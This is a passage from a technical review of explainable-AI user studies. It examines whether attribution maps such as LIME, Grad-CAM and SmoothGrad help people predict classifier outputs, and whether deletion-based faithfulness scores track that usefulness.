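The separate claim that faithfulness is not *necessary* requires an unfaithful map that helps someone. Suppose a map of the shape classifier marks the coat instead of the ears, and nearly all dogs with pointed ears have spotted coats. A person who learns that spots mean breed A has misunderstood the classifier but will usually predict its output correctly. The mistake shows up only when a spotted dog has round ears. A milder case is a map of the wolf classifier that marks snow across the whole picture, although the classifier relies only on the snow at the bottom. The map is partly wrong, but the person still learns to look for snow.

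Faithfulness can still matter even if both claims are true. Revising for an exam improves the odds of passing, though it is neither sufficient nor necessary. To show that faithfulness is irrelevant, a researcher would have to vary it while holding everything else about the maps constant, and find that people's predictions do not change. None of these theorems shows that, and the contrast between snow maps and ear maps for the husky-or-wolf classifier shows that a large enough difference in faithfulness does matter.

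## User studies of whether attribution maps help people predict a model

Theory doesn't settle how much attribution maps help people in practice. Whether maps help at all comes before whether more faithful maps help more, because if people predict a model about as well without maps, there is little benefit for differences in faithfulness to explain. Studies usually test this with forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, and the meaning of a good result depends heavily on the details of the test.

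### Maps that give away the answer

Suppose a method puts a bright square in the top left corner of a photograph whenever the husky-or-wolf classifier outputs "wolf", and in the top right corner whenever it outputs "husky". This map only encodes the output, so someone who sees it with every test photograph will work out the code after a few examples and then predict every output correctly, without learning whether the classifier relies on snow. If the map appears only with the learning examples, where the person already sees the output, the square gives them no extra information.

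The top corners have no effect on the classifier, so removing them first would hardly lower its output, and the map would have a poor deletion score. A test that leaks the answer could therefore rank this map above a faithful one, which would make a comparison of deletion scores with people's predictions misleading.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the test, people see an explanation for the same input whose output they have to predict. The definition in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still allows this. Hase and Bansal (2020) object in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that many explanations then make the task trivial. LIME, for example, also reports a predicted probability, which usually reveals the output. Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that used the same inputs for explanation and prediction.

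A heatmap without numbers can leak the model's output too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another, and gives the predictor the most important words of each test input. The paper reasons that these words contain no information beyond the input, but which words a map highlights depends on the model being predicted. If a film review contains both "sucks" and "funny", and the map highlights only "funny", a reader can guess that the model classified the review as positive.

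Some studies test only whether people can read a map. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people heatmaps over photographs that each contained at least two kinds of object and asked which class the model was focusing on. This tests whether the map clearly marks one object, but a person can answer without knowing anything about how the model behaves on other images.

Hiding the map during the test also makes practical sense because computing a map requires running the model. Anyone who has a map for a new input can also get the output and doesn't need to predict it. Maps are useful for prediction only if people learn something from them that applies to other inputs. Baer and colleagues, like Colin and colleagues, therefore withheld explanations during the test.

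One drawback is that people have to remember what they learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants found hard. Counterfactual simulation relies less on memory. The person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts what the model will do when that input is changed. The explanation stays in view, but it describes the original input, not the changed one.

### Guessing the true label

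People can often predict an accurate classifier's outputs by giving the right answer. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right on 80 of 100 images. A person who always gives the true label predicts 80 outputs correctly. If maps help a second person also anticipate half of the errors, that person predicts 90, so the maps add only 10 points. On a test with 50 correct outputs and 50 errors, the same two people would score 50 and 75, a difference of 25 points.

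Hase and Bansal used such a balanced test and made sure participants understood the balance. Balancing the test makes it easier to detect what people have learned about the model, but it exaggerates the practical benefit, because most outputs of a good classifier are correct. They also required an answer to every question. If people can skip questions, an explanation that applies to only a few inputs looks better than it is.

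The people without maps should see the same learning examples and outputs as the people with maps, since people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone. Comparing the map group with random guessing would credit the maps with everything people learned from the examples. Hase and Bansal wrote that no earlier evaluation had included this control, although *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) had used it a few months before.

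### Small gains when the test hides the map

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person and collected 2,166 responses. They used two models, one that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each participant did the following:

1. Study 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs.
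2. Predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. Predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

LIME is the closest of the study's five kinds of explanation to a plain attribution map. It showed participants five words or variables with their weights. The table gives the results for LIME. The first column is the average accuracy of all participants before they saw any explanations.

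| Part of the data | Accuracy before (%) | Change with LIME (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | 69.7 | +5.7 | ±9.1 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 63.1 | +5.3 | ±10.6 |
| Tables, both tests | 70.7 | +11.3 | ±8.8 |
| Text, both tests | 62.7 | +1.0 | ±9.6 |

LIME's only statistically significant gain was on tables, with forward and counterfactual simulation pooled. None of the five explanations significantly improved forward simulation when it was analysed separately. Two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons were significant at the 5 per cent level. About one would be expected by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so the result for tables is only suggestive.

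The study also doesn't show that LIME is useless for forward simulation, since the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15. The design may have exaggerated any gains, because participants studied the examples a second time when they received the explanations, and some might have improved from the second look alone.

One of the failures shows how hard it can be to apply a map to a new input. The model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events" as positive. The output changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME had given all three original words weights below 0.04, so a reader would expect replacing them to have little effect. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME had failed to find the words the output depended on. But LIME measures the effect of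 removing words, so its weights could be accurate for removal and still not predict the effect of replacing "human" with a word like "devoid".

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran a study on images with 64 participants who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat in seven photographs and a horse in seven others. Twelve similar photographs stayed on the screen with the network's outputs, so participants didn't have to rely on memory. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these 12 examples. Nobody saw a map for the test photograph, so the maps could not reveal the answer.

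Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, the difference is less than one extra correct prediction per person. The reported statistics imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from just above zero to about 11 points, so the true effect could be negligible or about twice the observed difference.

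Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 test photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so this strategy would have scored 71 per cent. The network also reported the animal in 9 of every 12 examples, so participants had a hint that "yes" was the more common output.

Many participants seem to have relied on the true label. They expected the network to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases, but it was right in 42.9 per cent. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct outputs, but 46.9 per cent of its false reports and 36.7 per cent of its misses.

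The maps changed what people thought the network relied on. When participants saw maps, 83.9 per cent of the features they named were ones a map could mark, such as legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6 per cent without maps. Participants without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. This makes it unlikely that the gain was small because people ignored the maps.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing these features helped so little. A map doesn't show how far the class score would fall if the legs were out of view, and it cannot mark a property of the whole image, such as its contrast. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, so it didn't show what was lacking.

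### Worse guesses with the maps in view

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) reports two experiments in which maps made people worse at predicting a classifier. Shen and Huang showed 150 online workers photographs that an ImageNet classifier had mislabelled. Workers saw the true label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. Those in the map condition also saw five maps of the photograph at once: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that keeps only the most important 20, 40 or 50 per cent of the image.

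In the first experiment, workers were right 73 per cent of the time with maps and 81 per cent without. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed these problems by using the same 200 photographs in both conditions and a separate group of workers for each. Workers were right 63 per cent of the time with maps and 73 per cent without (p < 0.01).

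The harm depended on the kind of error. The table shows the second experiment.

| Probable cause of the error | Photographs | With maps (%) | Without maps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look similar | 112 | 66 | 84 |
| The classifier relied on the background or scene | 18 | 41 | 59 |
| It chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74 | 71 |
| It used only part of the object | 44 | 57 | 52 |
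| The true label was itself wrong | 6 | 67 | 77 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The four wrong options came at random from the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which probably explains why people did so well without maps. If the classifier had mistaken a husky for a wolf, "wolf" would stand out among labels such as "teapot" and "carousel". People could answer just by knowing which things look alike, and maps that blacked out most of the picture may have distracted them from the resemblance.

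The experiments therefore show that maps can make people's guesses less accurate, but they don't test whether people can learn a model's rules from maps. Workers had no learning phase where they could notice, for example, that the classifier kept responding to snow. Shen and Huang also acknowledge that showing five maps together might have hidden the benefit of the best one.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture. The word always named the class for one network and was random for another. The researchers then measured the networks' accuracy on pictures without words to find out whether a network relied on the picture or on the printed word.

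Fifty online workers saw maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Each worker did this six times, seeing four images and their maps each time. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were roughly as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

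The study did not test forward simulation, because participants did not predict the network's outputs, and it had no group without maps. But someone who can't tell whether a network relies on the caption could not predict how it would classify an image of a cab captioned "cucumber". The result does not show whether the maps were unfaithful or people misread faithful ones. One reason to favour the first explanation is that whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so their maps must have given different impressions of the same network.

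### Ratings and simulated participants

Some studies ask people for ratings instead of predictions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience whether each map gave them enough information to understand the model's decision, and whether they trusted the classification.

Hase and Bansal checked whether people's ratings of explanations are related to how accurately they predict a model's output. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 before predicting the output for an altered input. On text, there was no clear relation. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring both perceived and actual understanding, partly to find out when people are overconfident.

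Several papers from 2026 apply simulation tests to large language models, which can explain their answers in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design like Hase and Bansal's and has both people and language models make the predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares verbal descriptions of attributions with the reasons a language model gives for its answers. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Hong and Roth found that such reasons make a model much easier to predict than attributions do.

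That comparison may not carry over to heatmaps or to human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* also warns that language models used as participants can bypass the explanation. A model that can work out the right answer by itself has the same advantage as a person who guesses the true label.

### Why the results differ

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images, 47 of which had a comparison without explanations. Of these 47, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm. Some studies are counted more than once because they found different effects in different conditions. Müller warns against reading these counts as an average, since a study is counted as showing a benefit whether the benefit was large or appeared in only one condition. The review also includes weak studies, and only about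 half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis.

Müller found no consistent benefit in any study where people predicted a model's output. Two studies found no benefit, Shen and Huang found harm, and in several others the effect depended on further conditions. Müller counts the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues separately, as a test of predicting whether the model is right. Including it would make the overall results slightly more favourable to attribution maps.

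Broader reviews also describe mixed results. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found explanations often had inconsistent effects on understanding and task performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes that explanations affect users in varied ways, sometimes contrary to their objective performance. Both cover many kinds of explanation, so they are less informative about attribution maps than Müller's review.

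Differences in the task explain much of the disagreement between studies. Müller argues, partly from the results of Colin and colleagues, that maps help when knowing where the model's evidence lies is enough to solve the task. Maps most consistently helped people detect biases, such as a classifier's reliance on snow. They did not help people understand why a model confuses two classes that look alike, and they rarely helped people classify images themselves.

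In research by Adebayo and colleagues that Müller reviews, attribution maps helped participants judge a biased model more realistically when it relied on a spurious pattern in the data. The maps didn't help when the problem was wrong training labels or randomised weights.

The studies also differ in what they compare maps against. Müller found no study in which maps beat random guessing, a very weak standard, in every condition. Maps usually did worse than other types of explanation, such as similar example images, but many of those comparisons were run by researchers presenting a new alternative, who had reason to choose tasks that suited it. The table compares the studies that measured people's predictions with and without maps.

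| Study | Comparison | Map of the test input visible | Change with maps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, LIME, forward test | Same people before explanations | No | +5.7, not significant |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Same examples without maps | No | +5.6 |
| Shen and Huang, first experiment | Other photographs without maps | Yes | −8 |
| Shen and Huang, second experiment | Same photographs without maps | Yes | −10 |

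People's prior knowledge determines how well they can predict a model without maps. When the model behaves as they expect, maps add little. This fits Müller's finding that, in tasks about the model, maps usually helped more when the model's output was wrong. Yang and colleagues, whom Müller cites, suggest that people assume images they find easy are also easy for a model, and that maps can correct this assumption.

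Shen and Huang's results seem to contradict this explanation, because the model misclassified all of their photographs and maps made people worse at predicting it. But most of the errors were between similar classes, where people's own sense of resemblance was already a good guide. The harm on errors caused by the background is harder to explain, since maps should help there. The evidence for it comes from only 18 photographs in the second experiment, and workers never saw several images with the same background, so they had no chance to notice a pattern that way.

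### How much benefit is left for faithfulness to explain

None of the prediction studies in the table compared maps of known faithfulness, so their weak results could come from unfaithful maps or from people's difficulty using faithful ones. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking that explanations are faithful before starting a user study, for example by masking the most important features. This would help separate these two causes, but only if the masking test measures faithfulness.

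Müller reports that even badly distorted maps rarely reduced people's performance. Most of these studies asked people to classify images or to accept a model's answer. People could often do this without using the map to locate the evidence, so it hardly mattered whether the map showed the right place.

If the gain of 5.6 points in the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues is typical, comparing two methods will be difficult. Suppose a more faithful method produces a gain of 5.6 points and a less faithful one a gain of 2.8. If individual scores varied as much as in that experiment, a study would need about 240 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues had 32 people with maps and 32 without.

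A misleading map, such as one that marks the ears for the husky-or-wolf classifier, can make people worse at predicting the model than they would be with no map. The difference between a good map and a misleading one can therefore be larger than the good map's benefit over no map, and it can be large even if maps help only slightly on average.

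## The study that compared deletion scores with people's predictions

The prediction studies discussed so far each tested one attribution method or presented several maps together, so they cannot show whether people learn more from methods with better deletion scores. Colin and colleagues tested six methods, each on a separate group of people. They measured how well each group learned to predict a classifier and compared the results with the methods' deletion scores. They found no sign that better scores went with better predictions, and they suspected that better scores might even go with worse ones.

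### How the experiment worked

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each of them $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. They ran three experiments, each with its own classifier and pair of classes. After screening, they analysed data from 242, 240 and 241 people, a total of 723.

Each experiment had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps from one method each: Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or Occlusion. A seventh group saw no maps. The eighth, a control group, saw maps that did not depend on the classifier. These maps came from a model of human vision and marked the parts of each photograph that tend to catch the eye. If people try harder just because every photograph comes with a map, the control maps should help too.

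Each participant did the following:

1. Practise on an easy version of the task with pictures of cats, then answer a quiz about the instructions.
2. Study five images with the classifier's outputs and, except in the no-explanation group, their maps.
3. Predict the output for seven new images without seeing maps of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice with other images.

Each person therefore saw 15 examples and made 21 predictions. The five latest examples stayed available during each test, so people did not have to memorise them. Each test also repeated one of these examples, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong, since the answer was still visible.

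They also excluded people who failed the practice or the quiz. They did this before forming the groups, so it could not favour one method over another. But it means the results describe attentive people who had already shown they could read a map.

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, much like Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier. The second sorted leaves into two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues chose families with similar leaf shapes so that people would have to notice finer features, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The third was a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and people had to predict whether it would label an animal a red fox or a kit fox, which it often confuses.

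Half of the outputs shown for huskies and foxes were errors, so someone who always named the true animal would score 50 per cent. The researchers did not control for prior knowledge of leaves, because they expected few participants to know any botany. Unlike Hase and Bansal, they never showed the true labels during training, and they gave each person only one condition, so nobody could improve by studying the same examples twice.

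### The Utility score

Colin and colleagues call their measure Utility. After a person has studied $K$ examples,

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\left(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\right)}{P\left(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\right)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the examples with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who studied the same examples without maps. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

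The overall Utility combines the three sessions. Colin and colleagues define it as an area under the curve of Utility-$K$, but the published values agree better with a simpler description in *CRAFT*, a later paper that reuses the test: average the accuracy over the three sessions and divide by the average without maps. For the huskies, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the time in the three sessions. Without maps, the figures were 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent. Grad-CAM's Utility is therefore

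$$\frac{77.6 + 85.7 + 84.1}{55.7 + 66.2 + 62.9} = \frac{247.4}{184.8} \approx 1.34$$

In terms of the 21 test images, this is about 17 correct predictions instead of 13.

Since Utility is a ratio, its highest possible value depends on how well people do without maps. They averaged 61.6 per cent for the huskies and 75.2 per cent for the leaves, so perfect predictions would give a Utility of 1.62 for the huskies but only 1.33 for the leaves. Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 would therefore have been impossible on the leaves. Percentage points are a fairer way to compare the datasets.

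### Results for huskies, leaves and foxes

The table gives each group's average accuracy over the three sessions, with Utility in brackets. An asterisk marks a group that did significantly better than the group without maps, after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Maps | Huskies and wolves (%) | Leaves (%) | Foxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Control | 58.6 (0.95) | 76.7 (1.02) | 56.1 (0.94) |
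| Saliency | 65.6 (1.06) | 84.8 (1.13)* | 60.0 (1.00) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 (1.06) | 79.6 (1.05) | 56.7 (0.95) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 (1.15) | 83.4 (1.11)* | 58.7 (0.98) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 (1.20)* | 85.0 (1.13)* | 55.6 (0.93) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 (1.34)* | 82.6 (1.10) | 53.7 (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9 (1.22)* | 82.6 (1.10) | 55.4 (0.92) |

For the huskies, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points (p < 0.001), Occlusion by 13 (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad by 12 (p = 0.034). These gains are much larger than the five or six points in the studies by Hase and Bansal and by Alqaraawi and colleagues. The task suits attribution maps, because anyone who sees that the background matters can work out the rule.

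For the leaves, Saliency (p = 0.004), SmoothGrad (p = 0.007) and Integrated Gradients (p = 0.03) each raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. For the foxes, chance could explain the differences between the eight groups, and accuracy with the best method, Saliency, was 0.1 points higher than with no maps.

We can also roughly estimate how precise these averages are from the F value that Colin and colleagues report for each dataset, which compares the variation between the groups with the variation between people in the same group. The F values and the averages imply that individual scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 14 points for the huskies, 10 for the leaves and 11 for the foxes. The difference between the averages of two groups of 30 people then has a standard error of about 3.7, 2.5 and 2.9 points, respectively.

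This gives Saliency a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to +6 points for the foxes. The experiment can't exclude a small benefit like the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found, but it excludes anything close to Grad-CAM's gain on the huskies.

The estimate also weakens the claim by Colin and colleagues that the control maps made people worse at predicting the classifier, which would suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none. On the huskies, the control group scored 3 points lower than the group without maps, a difference of less than one standard error, and on the leaves it scored slightly higher. A misleading map may well do harm, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The large gains on the huskies did not come from extra attention, because the control maps, which had no information about the classifier, produced no such gain.

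Colin and colleagues also name SmoothGrad as the most useful of the six methods. It was the only one with a significant benefit on two datasets. But Grad-CAM had a higher average Utility across those two datasets (1.22 against 1.17), so which method is more useful depends on whether one values consistency or the size of the gain.

### Why Saliency and Grad-CAM traded places

Saliency tied for last place on the huskies and for first on the leaves, while Grad-CAM fell from a clear first place to the middle of the ranking. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit evidence of different sizes.

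The husky classifier relies on the background, which covers a large area. Saliency breaks this area into many small specks because the gradient fluctuates from pixel to pixel. A person looking at the specks can't easily tell whether the classifier uses the whole background or some combination of small details. SmoothGrad averages out the fluctuations, and it did better than Saliency on the huskies.

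The leaf classifier seems to rely on veins or edges, which are thin. Saliency can mark them precisely, and smoothing adds little. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to follow a vein, and so are the patches that Occlusion covered in this study, which were a tenth of the image wide. Colin and colleagues add that people shown these coarser maps seemed to need longer to work out the classifier's rule.

The explanation fits the huskies well, where Grad-CAM's lead of 17 points over Saliency is far too large to be chance. There is less to explain on the leaves, where Saliency led Grad-CAM by 2.2 points, less than one standard error. The results from single sessions also don't clearly show that Grad-CAM started more slowly. It was only 1.3 points behind Saliency in the first session, and by the third they were level at 82.4 per cent. Most of Saliency's lead came from the second session.

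Grad-CAM lost its advantage on the leaves, but the data don't establish that Saliency was better there. The lost advantage still matters to anyone who picks a method from a single ranking, because the best method for a classifier that uses backgrounds may not be the best for one that uses veins, and users often don't know in advance which kind they have.

### The comparison with deletion scores

Colin and colleagues first hypothesized that the maps failed on the foxes because the maps were unfaithful there. To test this, they computed the deletion score of every method on every dataset and plotted Utility against one minus this score, so that a higher value counts as more faithful.

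Colin and colleagues found that the fox maps were not noticeably less faithful than the others by this measure, so a lack of faithfulness did not explain the failure. On the huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. They describe the relation between faithfulness and usefulness as weak and possibly negative, and write that too much focus on faithfulness seems to "come at the expense of usefulness".

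Others have repeated this stronger reading. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a negative correlation for the huskies and the leaves and says that high faithfulness might reduce usefulness, but it also notes that the correlations change from task to task and look very random. Colin and colleagues conclude on the web page for their software that making maps more faithful does not seem a promising direction for research.

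The study repeated the comparison with the insertion score and with μFidelity, which also accounts for the size of the attributions. Neither predicted Utility any better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022), which shares an author with the study, computes μFidelity by replacing 20 per cent of the image at a time, using the same replacement value as its deletion score.

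But all three scores are computed by replacing parts of the image and recording the model's output, so damage to the image can distort all of them. They are therefore not independent tests of faithfulness. If they fail to predict Utility, the reason could be that they measure faithfulness badly.

### How much six methods can show

Colin and colleagues plotted the deletion scores without listing them, and their text gives no correlation coefficient or significance test for the comparison. The number of methods alone shows how little such a test could have found. A correlation $r$ across $n$ methods is significant at the 5 per cent level if

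$$|r| > \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

where $t$ is the critical value of Student's t distribution with $n - 2$ degrees of freedom. For six methods, $t$ is 2.78 and the correlation has to exceed 0.81 in size.

Suppose the plot for the huskies had a correlation of −0.3, which would look like a weak negative relation. With six methods, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.89 to 0.68, so the true relation could be strongly negative, absent or clearly positive. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment with six methods would detect it only about one time in six. Researchers would need about 29 methods to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

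Combining the huskies and the leaves gives 12 points and lowers the threshold to 0.58. The foxes add little because no method helped there. But the combined points come from different classifiers, whose deletion scores are not directly comparable. Each dataset's six Utility values also rely on the same group without maps, so if that group happened to do badly, all six would be too high. Comparing methods only within each dataset avoids both problems but raises the threshold to about 0.60.

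Another problem is that the ranking of methods on the leaves is mostly noise, so even a perfect measure of usefulness could not be expected to predict it. The six groups that saw attribution maps averaged between 79.6 and 85.0 per cent, and five of them were within 2.4 points of one another. By the estimate above, these six averages vary only about 1.2 times as much as we would expect if all the maps were equally useful, compared with about 6 times for the huskies.

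The remaining evidence is essentially one dataset with six methods, and it supports only the claim that no link between deletion scores and Utility was visible. That is still a useful warning, because researchers often pick a method by its deletion score. On the huskies, the choice of method made a difference of up to 17 points, and someone who relied on the score could easily have picked one of the least useful methods. The claim that greater faithfulness reduces usefulness would need a clearly negative correlation, and the study includes no test that shows one.

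### Differences in appearance

Even a strong negative correlation would not show that making a map more faithful makes it less useful, because the six methods differ in many ways besides faithfulness, most visibly in how scattered their maps are. The deletion score seems to favour scattered maps, but these were hard to read on the huskies, as Colin and colleagues argue. Scatter alone could produce a negative correlation between the score and Utility, even if greater faithfulness always helped people.

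A small example shows how. Suppose a person's accuracy is

$$60 + 10\,F - 15\,S$$

where $F$ is the map's true faithfulness and $S$ is how scattered it is, both between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the measured faithfulness is $0.5 + 0.2F + 0.3S$, because scattered maps get an undeserved bonus.

| Map | True faithfulness | Scatter | Measured faithfulness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 65 |
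| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 57.5 |
| Scattered | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 50 |

The measured score rises as accuracy falls, which gives a perfect negative correlation. Yet raising the true faithfulness of any of these maps from 0.5 to 1 would improve accuracy by 5 points. The study neither shows nor rules out that the real numbers look like this.

The value that replaced deleted pixels could also have affected the comparison. Integrated Gradients started from an image of zeros, and Occlusion set its patches to zero. If the deletion score also used zeros, it favoured these two methods.

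### Map complexity as a predictor

Colin and colleagues' second hypothesis was that some maps are too complicated to understand. A natural measure of a map's complexity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. No general procedure can compute this length, so they used the map's size as a JPEG file instead. Smooth maps compress into smaller files than speckled ones.

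They found that simpler maps were more useful on the huskies, where the most useful method also produced the simplest maps. The result on the leaves was inconclusive. The fox maps were no more complex than the others, so complexity did not explain why those maps failed.

The husky result is suggestive, but it has two possible explanations. People may find simple maps easier to read, or coarse maps may have helped because the husky classifier relies on a large area. If the second explanation is right, coarse maps would be no better for a classifier that uses fine details. The results on leaves could in principle distinguish between these explanations, but the methods differ too little there.

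Some caution is also needed because there are ten correlations, from five measures (deletion, insertion, μFidelity, file size and the similarity of classes) on two datasets. If none of the correlations were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5 per cent level would be $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent.

### The similarity of the two classes

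Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that maps don't show what the classifier detects. This should matter most when the marked parts of the two classes look alike. To test this, they cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and measured how similar the patches of one class were to those of the other. They calculated similarity as one minus LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to measure the difference between two images and agrees well with human judgements.

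They report a strong negative correlation between this similarity and Utility. Unlike the deletion scores, the similarity values appear in a table, so readers can compute the correlations and see what produces them.

| Dataset | Average similarity | Average Utility of the six methods | Correlation across the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.29 | 1.17 | −0.97 |
| Leaves | 0.34 | 1.10 | −0.62 |
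| Foxes | 0.39 | 0.95 | −0.31 |

Across all 18 points, the correlation is −0.75. Much of it comes from the averages of the three datasets, which fall in the expected order. But three datasets are few, and they also differ in the classifier, what people know about the classes and how simple the classifier's rule is. Any of these differences could explain why maps helped with huskies and not with foxes. When methods are compared only within each dataset, the correlation weakens to −0.46, which is just short of significance.

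Colin and colleagues also suggest that maps may stop being useful once similarity passes a certain threshold, however faithful they are. Integrated Gradients is an exception in their table. It helped people significantly on the leaves even though its similarity there was 0.411, at least as high as every value for the foxes.

The correlation of −0.97 on the huskies is the most striking, and it may reflect faithfulness. The husky classifier relies on snow and grass. A map that correctly marks the background highlights snow for one class and grass for the other, which look quite different, while a map that wrongly marks the animals highlights fur for both. For this classifier, low similarity could therefore be a sign that a map marks the right evidence.

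If so, the most faithful maps of the husky classifier were also the most useful, and the deletion score did not reflect their faithfulness. This reading is speculative, since a coarse map might yield distinct patches for other reasons. But it shows how faithfulness could be linked to usefulness even if deletion scores are not linked to Utility.

### The same test with concepts

If maps fail because they don't show what the classifier detects, an explanation that shows this should work better. *CRAFT* tested this idea on the same three tasks. Its method collects many crops of the images that the classifier assigns to a class, then finds concepts by looking for patterns that recur in the network's internal activations. Participants saw example crops for each concept and heatmaps of where the concepts occurred in the image.

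One group saw these full explanations, and another saw the concepts without the heatmaps. A third saw explanations from ACE, an older method for extracting concepts. Each group had between 22 and 32 people. The table gives each group's Utility.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
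| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

*CRAFT* claims a significant improvement on two of the three tasks but reports no significance test for Utility. The improvement on the husky task is probably real, because people who saw the full explanations were right 94.5 per cent of the time, 12 percentage points more than with Grad-CAM. On the leaf task, the lead over SmoothGrad was about 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

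In both comparisons, the figures for the group without maps are identical to those of Colin and colleagues, so the new participants were compared with people recruited for that earlier study. The two studies had different requirements for admitting workers, which could account for part of any difference between the groups.

The husky results show that location still helps. Accuracy was 84.8 per cent with concepts alone, only slightly above Grad-CAM's 82.5, and 94.5 per cent with both concepts and heatmaps. Knowing where each concept occurs therefore seems to have added about 10 points.

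*CRAFT* also includes a version of the deletion test that removes concepts instead of pixels. The model's output fell faster when concepts were removed in order of CRAFT's own importance estimates than when the order came from the older, gradient-based estimates that ACE uses. CRAFT also had a higher Utility than ACE on all three tasks, so the method with the more faithful estimates was also more useful here. But CRAFT and ACE also extract different concepts and present them differently, so this result doesn't prove that faithfulness helps, just as the results for attribution maps didn't prove that it hurts.

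Neither CRAFT nor ACE helped people on the foxes. People who saw CRAFT's full explanations were right 52 per cent of the time and the ACE group averaged 47 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw no explanations. Since CRAFT does show what the classifier detects, this is evidence against the idea that maps failed on the foxes only because they don't show it.

Another possibility is that the network's confusion of the two foxes follows no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. In that case no explanation would help much, however faithful it was. Fel considers a related idea, that the problem may lie in the networks themselves because they solve tasks differently from people. Fel also describes training networks to imitate human explanations, which made the networks more accurate as well.

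## Other comparisons of automatic scores with human performance

Several other studies have compared automatic scores with human performance, and most conclude that the scores poorly predict how well people do. Because these studies tested different scores on different tasks, they can't simply be cited alongside Colin and colleagues as evidence that faithfulness doesn't help people. One used only localization metrics, and another gave participants a task that didn't require them to think about a model. The main exception to the negative findings is a study of text, in which people guessed a classifier's output better when the explanations did better on a deletion test.

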